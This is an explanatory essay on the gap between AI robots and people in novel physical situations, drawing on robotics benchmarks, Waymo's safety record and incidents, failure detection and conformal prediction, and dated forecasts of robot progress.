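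The best direct test so far had discouraging results, though it is old. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner for tasks related to fetching someone butter. The models decided where the robot should go, what to look for and when to send a message. The robot needed no dexterity, so the test measured planning separately from the skilled movements that a vision-language-action model (VLA) would normally handle.

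In a test where language models controlled a robot, the best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with routes that took several steps and with understanding what people needed. For example, the robot had to wait until the person had picked up the butter before driving away.

Sharrock and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model tuned for reasoning about physical scenes, and found that this tuning did not improve the score. That counts against the idea that some extra training about the physical world is all a language model needs to become a good planner, at least with the training available in 2025.

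But Sharrock and colleagues published their results in October 2025, five months before the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Those scores have risen so much since that a 40% score from 2025 is weak evidence of how Astra or Fable 5.2 would do with the same vacuum cleaner. Newer models also did much better than older ones in Anthropic's tests of language models supervising a VLA.

Robots will still fail in other ways if planning improves. A better planner would have helped π0.7 toast a bagel, because that robot could already do the steps when a person coached it, but would not have fixed the LIBERO models' trouble with new camera angles and starting poses.

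Even with a perfect planner, a robot would be limited by how reliably it carries out each movement, since small failure rates compound over a long chore. The planner can have the robot retry a failed step, but only if it detects the failure, which depends on how well it interprets the camera images.

A robot's planner also has less time than a player in these games. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so the grid doesn't change until the model chooses an action. A robot's surroundings can change while its planner is still computing, as when a pan of hot oil keeps heating.

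## What deployed machines do when they meet the unexpected

Driverless taxis, which must respond to constantly changing surroundings, are the longest public test of robots among strangers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but they have blocked an ambulance, driven past stopped school buses and entered a flooded road.

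### Waymo's crash record

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares those miles with human driving in the same places. It counts the crashes its cars were involved in, regardless of fault, using reports it must file under federal rules. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage data for the same counties. These rates exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

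| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals can be calculated from the crash counts if the human rates are treated as exact. The first is the widest because the figures imply only three serious crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Deaths are rarer still, so comparing death rates would take many more miles.

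Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data and uses methods that have passed peer review. The latest peer-reviewed version, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Outsiders have also checked parts of the claim. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types and uses no mileage, so it can't show how often the cars crash. But it finds the same pattern, with intersection and single-vehicle crashes making up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

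A more serious objection is that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, some of them in old cars with few safety features. An insurance study accounted for the age of the cars but not the condition of the drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. The record shows that its cars are safer than the average driver on these streets, but not how much safer they are than a careful one.

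Smaller uncertainties bias the comparison in different directions. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for crashes with any injury, using a national estimate that 32% of them go unreported, which may not fit each city. It doesn't correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. It also can't adjust for time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night.

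None of these objections seems large enough to cancel a reduction of over 80%. The more important limitation is that the table counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that hold up an ambulance without touching it or pass a school bus without hitting a child.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights and programmed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. In some cases, though, the software also sends a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the reply.

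Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level from about 5 pm and the staff fell behind. Some cars stood still at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or sending them back to their depots.

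Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. A summary of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 cars there. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the cars at least 63 times. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and that it can't be sure cars needed help every time they received it.

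The city's account is less favorable to Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo more than 20 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line. The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, also found a Waymo car in the way, well before the backlog that Waymo describes.

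Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the dark traffic lights, since the cars got through thousands of them. But passengers and ambulance crews depend on the whole system, including the people who respond to the cars' queries.

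Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. The second change shifts some of the risk, because cars will now cross some junctions that a person would previously have checked.

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for these buses and then drive past while the lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases by early December. A student was still in the road in one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

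This happened because the rule that Waymo's cars wait for school buses conflicted with another rule, that they not obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

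The cars had handled this situation with the buses before their software changed, so the failure was one of reliability rather than of coping with novelty. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall. For software, a recall is a formal report of a defect and its remedy, and no car has to go back to a garage. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

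The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

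Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stationary. The car initially behaved better than they did, and it was a human remote agent who gave the wrong answer. A driver on the spot can hear the bus and see the children at the kerb, whereas an agent a thousand miles away has to judge from the camera footage.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo told Reuters that its cars had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

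### Floods, roadworks and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water. The company recalled 3,791 cars.

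On the same day, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an autonomous system is meant to work, to exclude fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a software remedy when it filed the report. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* says Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service.

Errors at freeway roadworks have been harder to fix. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven into closed construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo took its cars off freeways and began installing an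 update on 16 June.

Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, citing Waymo's later filing, reports that between 1 October and 6 November eight cars again entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could go, but three days later three more drove into a construction zone. Nobody was hurt, but California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

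The same filing describes a stranger failure. In May, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the order to stop but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

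The cars have done better with sudden physical danger. In January, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries to the NTSB. Waymo also says an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Investigators had not yet confirmed this, but one would expect a computer to be good at braking quickly. The car in San Antonio had plenty of time but misjudged what to do.

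### Many cars failing together

A fleet of robots shares one program and often one control centre. Suppose a company runs 829 cars, and each has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about eight get stuck on an average day, and there are hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose instead that something stops all the cars at once on one day in a hundred, and none get stuck on the other 99. The average is still about eight cars a day, but on that one day the city has 829 stationary cars.

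An average failure rate can't distinguish between these two fleets, though a city's fire department would much prefer the first. Crash statistics per million miles have the same weakness, because a single evening, however bad, adds very few miles to the total.

The cars in San Francisco all ran the same software, faced the same dark traffic lights and waited for the same group of people. An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a group can fall behind. Suppose ten agents each handle 60 requests an hour, and 800 cars each send one request every two hours. The agents can handle 600 requests an hour and receive 400, so no car waits long. If a power cut makes each car send two requests an hour, the agents receive 1,600. Within about six minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait about ten minutes, quite possibly in a junction.

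Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stationary robotaxis were also blocking others that evening. Someone may have to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult when the control system treats each car as independent. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Without a connection, a car can't get help from remote staff, however many are on duty.

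Many human drivers can also fail at the same time, for instance on an icy morning. The power cut caused congestion by itself, and San Francisco's officials concede that they can't separate its effects from those of the stranded cars. But human drivers at a junction where the lights are out don't all wait for a reply from the same office, and an ambulance crew can usually get a driver to pull over by sounding the siren.

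Sharing one program also lets a correction reach every car within days. The new power-cut alerts are an example of the learning from experience that Levine hopes for. The school bus and roadworks cases fit the reliability view better, because violations continued after Waymo had found a cause and installed a remedy. They fit less well with the view that machines fail mainly at events no training set could cover, since buses and traffic cones are among the most predictable things on an American road.

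### How often the cars need help

Remote assistance is information or advice that a human agent gives a driverless vehicle from a distance. The agent answers a question or suggests a route, while the car's software still steers and brakes. After the collision in Santa Monica, for example, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

It is hard to establish how much the cars depend on this. Waymo says only that its cars "may occasionally" request a check at a dark traffic light. It reports stoppages to the state every quarter but claims the data is confidential, and it disclosed the December total as an exception. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of stoppages made public to help it plan for emergencies. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

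The December figures give a rough upper limit on the share of crossings with a long wait on one unusual day. If each of the 1,593 long stops had happened at a different dark light, they would amount to about 23% of the 7,000 crossings. The true share must be lower, since some stops had other causes. The figures give no limit on how often the cars sent requests for help, because a request that an agent answers within two minutes doesn't count as a stoppage.

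A request for help isn't always evidence that the car can't drive. Asking can be part of doing the job well, as when a new shop assistant checks the price of an unlabelled item. A low rate of requests could mean that the machine rarely needs help, or that it fails to detect when it does.

### Can a machine tell that it is out of its depth?

In most of the cases above, the software detected the deep water, the stopped bus or the officer's signal, but the car still did the wrong thing. The cars apparently didn't recognise some of the closed lanes at all. A machine that could detect when its situation was unlike its training would at least have the chance to stop or call someone.

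Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. One simple method uses the features that a network extracts from an image. The engineers run the training images through the network and record the average value μ of a feature and its typical spread σ. For a new image with the value z, they calculate

|z − μ| / σ

If a feature averages 10 across the training images with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scores 17 is 3.5 standard deviations from the average, and the system might flag anything beyond 3. Practical versions combine many features and account for correlations between them. Another method trains several networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on scenes that resemble the training examples and disagree on other scenes, so the system can treat disagreement as a warning.

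Both methods measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. A kitchen with bright red wallpaper may look very unfamiliar to a robot without changing what it has to do with the carrot. The junction where the officer disappeared from view probably looked like any other clear junction. It was dangerous because of something that had happened a few seconds earlier, which a detector that examines one image at a time would miss.

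False alarms are another problem because real surprises are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is beyond a car's abilities, and a detector catches 95% of those scenes but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 scenes, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. The remote staff would spend nearly all their time confirming that nothing was wrong, and after 100 false alarms they may not look carefully at the next alert.

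### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a way to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their robot uses a language model as its planner. For each step, the model lists several possible actions, and the researchers read off the probability it assigns to each. These probabilities may be far too high or too low. An option scored at 80% need not be right 80% of the time, so a rule of acting whenever the best option scores above, say, 80% may be unreliable.

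They set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. The robot's developers first collect past cases in which they know the right action. In each case they record the probability that the model gave to that action. With n cases and an acceptable rate of missing the right action, ε, they count up from the lowest recorded probability to number

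k = (n + 1) × ε, rounded down

and use that probability as the threshold. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least as high. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

For example, suppose the developers have 19 past cases and accept missing the right action 10% of the time. Then k = 20 × 0.1 = 2, so they take the second-lowest probability. If the three lowest are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.22. The robot then finds a plastic bowl and a metal one on a counter and has to choose what to put in the microwave.

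| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Metal bowl | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Plate | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| None of these | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After the first instruction, both bowls remain above 0.22, so the robot asks which one the person means. After the second, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

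If the new case comes from the same pool as the 19 old ones, the probability the model gives to the right action is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 cases. The robot drops the right action only if this probability is one of the two lowest, which happens 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. Cautious developers can choose 5%, which lowers the threshold to 0.08, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

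The misses would compound over several steps, so Ren and colleagues also calibrate on whole plans, using the lowest probability at any step in each plan. The guarantee then covers the complete task.

But the argument assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which isn't true of novel situations. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the planner might give the right action a score below 0.22 in 40% of cases rather than 10%, and the calculation wouldn't show it. The worst outcome is a confidently wrong planner. If it gives 0.95 to putting the metal bowl in the microwave, only that option remains and the robot doesn't ask for help. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a robot can meet it while failing in every case of some rare type.

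The method also assumes that the person asked will give the right answer, and it does not account for how long the answer will take. The agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer, and the agents in San Francisco took too long to respond.

### Spotting failure while a robot is moving

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements rather than a short list of options, so developers need a different signal. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal features of VLAs during successful and failed attempts, then trained a small detector to turn those features into a score for how likely an attempt was to fail. The detector updates the score as the robot works, so it can warn of a failure before it happens.

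The failure detector was tested with OpenVLA, π0 and a variant of π0, in simulation and on real robots, including on tasks missing from its training. It generally did better than the alternatives tested. This suggests that failures at different tasks leave similar traces inside the network, which is encouraging for a robot that has to do new tasks. But the detector learned from recorded failures, and an unfamiliar task on the same robot is much less novel than an event nobody foresaw.

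Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold here too, using data from successful attempts. This limits how often the alarm interrupts a robot that would have succeeded, but not how many failures the alarm misses, which is what the robot's users care about.

A second model can also monitor the first, as the language models did in Anthropic's tests, but if it stops bad movements, it will stop some good ones too.

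Even a perfect alarm helps only if the robot can do something safe when it goes off. A warehouse arm can stop and wait for a person. But a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance, and a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely switch off its motors. Developers have to find a safe response for each situation in advance, and the usual response may be wrong for an event they didn't foresee.

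## How long the gap is likely to last

How much companies should invest in alarms and remote staff depends partly on how long their machines will need them. Forecasts run from a few years to several decades. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but people also mean different things when they call the gap durable.

### What "durable" could mean

The strongest claim is that the gap is permanent in principle, so no machine could ever match a competent person. None of the critics discussed so far claims this. Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit rules, and Brooks wants robots to learn from touch. People handle new situations with brains and hands, which are physical objects, so anyone who claims the gap is permanent has to explain what about them engineers could never copy.

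The gap might instead last until somebody finds a new method. That could take two years or fifty, and the method may already be published. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the work behind it. He was right. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper dated from June 2017. But Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models.

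A third possibility is that the gap is already closing at a measurable rate. How long it lasts then depends on that rate and on how reliable the machine has to be. Suppose a robot fails at a chore 20% of the time, and its failure rate halves at regular intervals.

| Failure rate halves every | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
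| 2 years | 8.6 years | 15.3 years |

The same robot could be less than two years from being good enough, or more than fifteen.

The three views lead to different predictions for the next few years. If learning from examples has a limit, models should keep mastering each kind of test after developers train for it, then fail on the next unfamiliar kind until someone changes the method. If data and experience are enough, success on tasks that nobody demonstrated should rise every year without a new method. If reliability is the slower problem to solve, the range of tasks robots can do should grow quickly, but owners should still use them mainly where mistakes do little harm or a person is on call.

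### How quickly digital tests fall

In about six months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March 2026 to between 62.7% and 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

Models have gone from failing simulated robot tests to passing them almost as fast. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO-PRO in 2025, two of the three models they tested failed every attempt on one suite. About a year later, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored above 95% on a group of LIBERO tests that included LIBERO-PRO.

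RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robot arms, dates from July 2026. In September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts without training for the tasks. The best of 40 policies built for robots succeeded in 19.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in 0.9%. By October, Astra had reached 81.9% in the other study.

That last jump came mostly from easier conditions. The October testers gave Astra demonstrations beforehand and allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. The simulator also paused while Astra computed. A standard RoboDojo attempt contains 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. Astra did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own.

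Some digital tests have stayed hard for longer. Astra solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems in its main run. But where the goal is clear and a failed attempt does no harm, a hard test published today may not stay hard for much more than a year.

### Is there a similar record for physical work?

There is no good long-run data series on how well robots do physical work. A good one would test the same robots on the same tasks every year, with outsiders counting the successes and people doing the tasks for comparison.

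The closest attempt so far covers less than three months. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine general-purpose models control a pair of real robot arms directly, without a policy trained for robots. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each model tried each task 20 times in each configuration, making at most 40 moves each time. Among models released between July and October 2026, the best score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days.

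The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. That leaves room for only one more doubling, so the trend can't continue for long in its present form. The score also counts partial progress, so a robot that puts one of three objects in the safe scores 25% even if it knocks the object out again. Few attempts finished the whole task. Astra graded the footage although it was one of the nine models. Nobody measured how well a person could do with the same arms and move limit.

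Even so, the newer models were better at specific physical skills. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of attempts to grasp an object, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. But no model stood two bottles upright, and only 6 of 180 attempts got one upright. The bottles were almost out of the arms' reach, which explains some of these failures.

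Other records of progress are weaker. Generalist's rise from 64% to 99% on three tasks in about five months is the company's own count, and its growing hours of recordings measure training data rather than what the robots could do. At RoboCup, the competition's trustees play football against the robots every year. Biswas told AIhub that beating the robots used to be trivial and is now "getting less easy", but there is no score to track over time.

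The clearest data series on machines working among the public is the number of cities with a Waymo service, which rose from three to five during 2025. Waymo promised to reach ten in 2026. Nobody sits at the wheel in these cities, but the count doesn't show whether the cars manage without human help. Brooks cites a belief that robotaxis get remote help every few miles, but the companies don't publish figures that would confirm or refute this.

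In November, *ManipScope* (2026) reported results for twelve robot policies on a new benchmark with three levels. The best scores were 67% on the first, 44% on the second and 26% on the third, and no single policy came top on all three. If researchers run the same tasks on next year's policies, they could start a useful record of whether the gap is narrowing.

The limited evidence suggests that physical skill is improving quickly from a low base, but it doesn't yet show how quickly the failures that matter to a customer are disappearing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also judges that general-purpose handling of objects has lagged behind perception and planning.

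### Why a sprinting robot may not be able to do the laundry

The fastest robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, according to Understanding AI. Another account gives the 2026 time as 8.64 seconds. Either time is faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds.

Running is hard, but the robot mostly has to predict how its own body will move. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". By contrast, a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when a robot picks them up.

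Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University makes a similar comparison in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). A finishing line stays put, whereas a T-shirt changes shape as soon as the robot lifts a corner, and a towel may hide one sleeve. Fung says no robot can yet reliably do the whole job of washing, drying, folding and ironing clothes.

Brooks says the acrobatic robots have practised for exactly the floors and walls they perform on, and could not walk through an unfamiliar house with a towel on the floor. Legs may even make handling objects harder, because a humanoid has to control the forces through its whole body as it leans, while a robot on wheels can reach for a block without having to keep its balance. The fall in sprint times reflects real progress in balance and motors, but it gives no basis for estimating when robots will fold shirts.

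### What better reasoning would not fix

Tests of Astra on real robots help to separate reasoning from the rest of the problem. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes trials on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. People gave the model written guidance about each robot but no demonstrations.

| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
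| Folding cloth with one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way around and searching, on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, with three types of arm | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, but the difference in success rates between moving a block and inserting a plug is too large to be luck. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game can presumably work out where a plug goes, but it may lack the vision or touch to guide the plug through the last few millimetres.

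The lack of touch is part of the trouble. In Leet and colleagues' bowl-stacking task, the bowls' sides were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. The weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried again, while the stronger models lifted the gripper a little to check. Better reasoning made up for the missing sense in that case, though it took extra moves, but a robot can't tell from a test lift whether a glass is about to crack.

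Cameras limit what a robot can do too. When a single arm held a flower over a vase, the stem blocked the arm's close-up view of the opening, and the flower ended up beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then put the flower in. A one-armed robot would need another camera.

Brooks says suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles over the past eight years, while hands with fingers have improved very slowly. In the trials with Astra, a pair of dexterous hands failed all three attempts to grasp something, then succeeded in all three after people wrote grasping routines for them. This means the hands were capable of the task, but the model could not work out how to do it by itself.

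Hardware also wears out. During repeated grasps, a finger joint stalled and the hand reached 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for it. Another robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers. Slow thinking adds to the strain, because an arm has to hold its position against gravity while it waits for the next command. Leet and colleagues saw arms overheat for this reason with Gemini 4 Argon. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe movements damaged equipment in their trials on real arms.

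Robots can be durable. Brooks mentions a Sawyer robot from his former company that had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of about four years without a break, when its factory in Oregon shut it down. But it was a fixed upper body with simple arms. A walking robot with five-fingered hands has many more parts that can fail, and it may fall on someone if it loses power.

Cost depends on speed as well as the machine's price. The robots that did Holson's household challenges mostly took four to ten times as long as a person. To do the work for less than a person, such a robot would have to cost less than a quarter to a tenth as much per hour, and less still if it sometimes failed. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, Astra's fastest setting completed a subtask every 1.1 minutes, at an average of $4.51 each. At that average, putting three objects in a safe and closing it, which takes four subtasks,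 would cost about $18. But computing prices are falling fast. The cheapest model's cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days.

Finally, real trials take time. A company can spread 3,000 attempts at a chore over 100 robots and finish in a day or two, but it can't speed up a wear test this way. Testing directly whether a robot hand survives 10,000 hours of use takes nearly 14 months, even if the hand runs nonstop. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but then they have to show that the parts fail in the same way as in normal use.

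### Could AI speed up the hardware too?

AI that can do research might loosen each of these constraints. It could design fingers and touch sensors, write more accurate simulations of contact, and choose experiments that need fewer trials. If so, robot hands could improve faster over the next decade than their slow progress so far suggests.

The possible speedup depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a new hand takes six months to design and six months to build and test. If design became ten times faster, the cycle would shrink from 12 months to 6.6, making it less than twice as fast. But better simulation might also reduce the number of prototypes. If a good hand then needed three generations instead of five, the programme would shrink from five years to about 20 months.

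Models already do some of the supporting work in robotics. According to Leet and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's tests, models that wrote code and trained policies were more reliable than models that controlled the robot directly. Astra used video to grade 1,800 real robot attempts for Leet's team. It also wrote its own guide to one mobile robot before working on it, using the manufacturer's documents and live sensor readings.

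These examples involve software and written instructions. They make faster training and testing plausible, but they don't show that AI has yet produced a better hand, a cheaper motor or a tougher touch sensor.

### Forecasts with dates

In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that humanoid robots were less than five years from wide use in factories, which would be before March 2030, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). He had just announced software for humanoids, so he was also promoting a product.

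In the same month as Huang's forecast, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Six months later, he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes both Huang and Brooks.

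The two forecasts conflict less than they seem. Factories could buy thousands of humanoids by 2030 to carry boxes, which takes little dexterity, or buy them before the robots are profitable. Brooks's word "pathetic" is also imprecise, and he accepts that robot hands may improve markedly by 2036 and still fit that description.

Understanding AI interviewed many robotics experts in 2026 and expects it to take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome all the obstacles to humanoids. But one humanoid company's chief executive, cited by Brooks, expects robots in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks points out that no technology, including mobile phones, has ever spread nearly that fast.

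His older forecasts can be checked more precisely. In 2018 he wrote that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would arrive no earlier than 2030 in an expensive version and 2035 in an affordable one. In mid-2026 he thought even those last two dates might be too optimistic, because no laboratory had yet demonstrated such a robot among real clutter and stairs.

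### How earlier forecasts turned out

Driverless cars are the best-known case of overoptimistic predictions. Brooks has tracked 20 predictions that car and technology executives made around 2017. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. His definition of fully self-driving is strict, since it excludes cars that need remote staff, but the executives had promised cars that drove themselves.

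Brooks has made mistakes in the other direction. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Eight years before that date, he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He still hesitates to call his prediction wrong, because Waymo uses remote staff and its cars don't always stop exactly where he wants.

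Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, also marks two robot forecasts as correct about 18 months before their deadline. He had predicted that before 2028 robots would not be helping old people with several physical tasks, or carrying parcels from a van through the front door. He will probably be right, given how long products take to reach the market. But marking a forecast correct early removes the risk of being wrong, and "not before" forecasts are easy to meet if the date is far enough away.

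Sceptics have been less accurate about what language models can do. In late 2025, Scientific American compared the models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land. Within a year, one such model, Astra, had beaten 40 specialised policies in simulation and was picking up objects with real robots. The comparison still partly holds for delicate work. Astra built a tower of blocks in only 2% of simulated attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy. It poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best specialised policy.

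These cases suggest that optimists tend to underestimate how long it takes to turn a working demonstration into a dependable product, and that sceptics tend to underestimate what an existing method can do. The sample is small, and Brooks chose much of it. If the pattern holds for robots, impressive new abilities should arrive soon and dependable household machines considerably later, probably after 2030.

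### What should change the estimate

Repeating the same tests would provide the most useful evidence. If a model in late 2027 can insert the plug in ten attempts out of eleven and stand up the bottles, without demonstrations and in minutes rather than an hour, the estimate should become shorter. It should become longer if scores on real arms level off at about 60% while simulated scores approach 100%, because that would suggest that touch, hands or wear is the limit.

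Companies could help by publishing how many robots each remote worker looks after and how many hours a robot works between repairs. A tenfold improvement in both over two years, in buildings that weren't rearranged for the robots, would be much stronger evidence of progress than another sprint record. If the number of remote workers grows as fast as the number of robots, the robots are becoming more common without becoming more independent.

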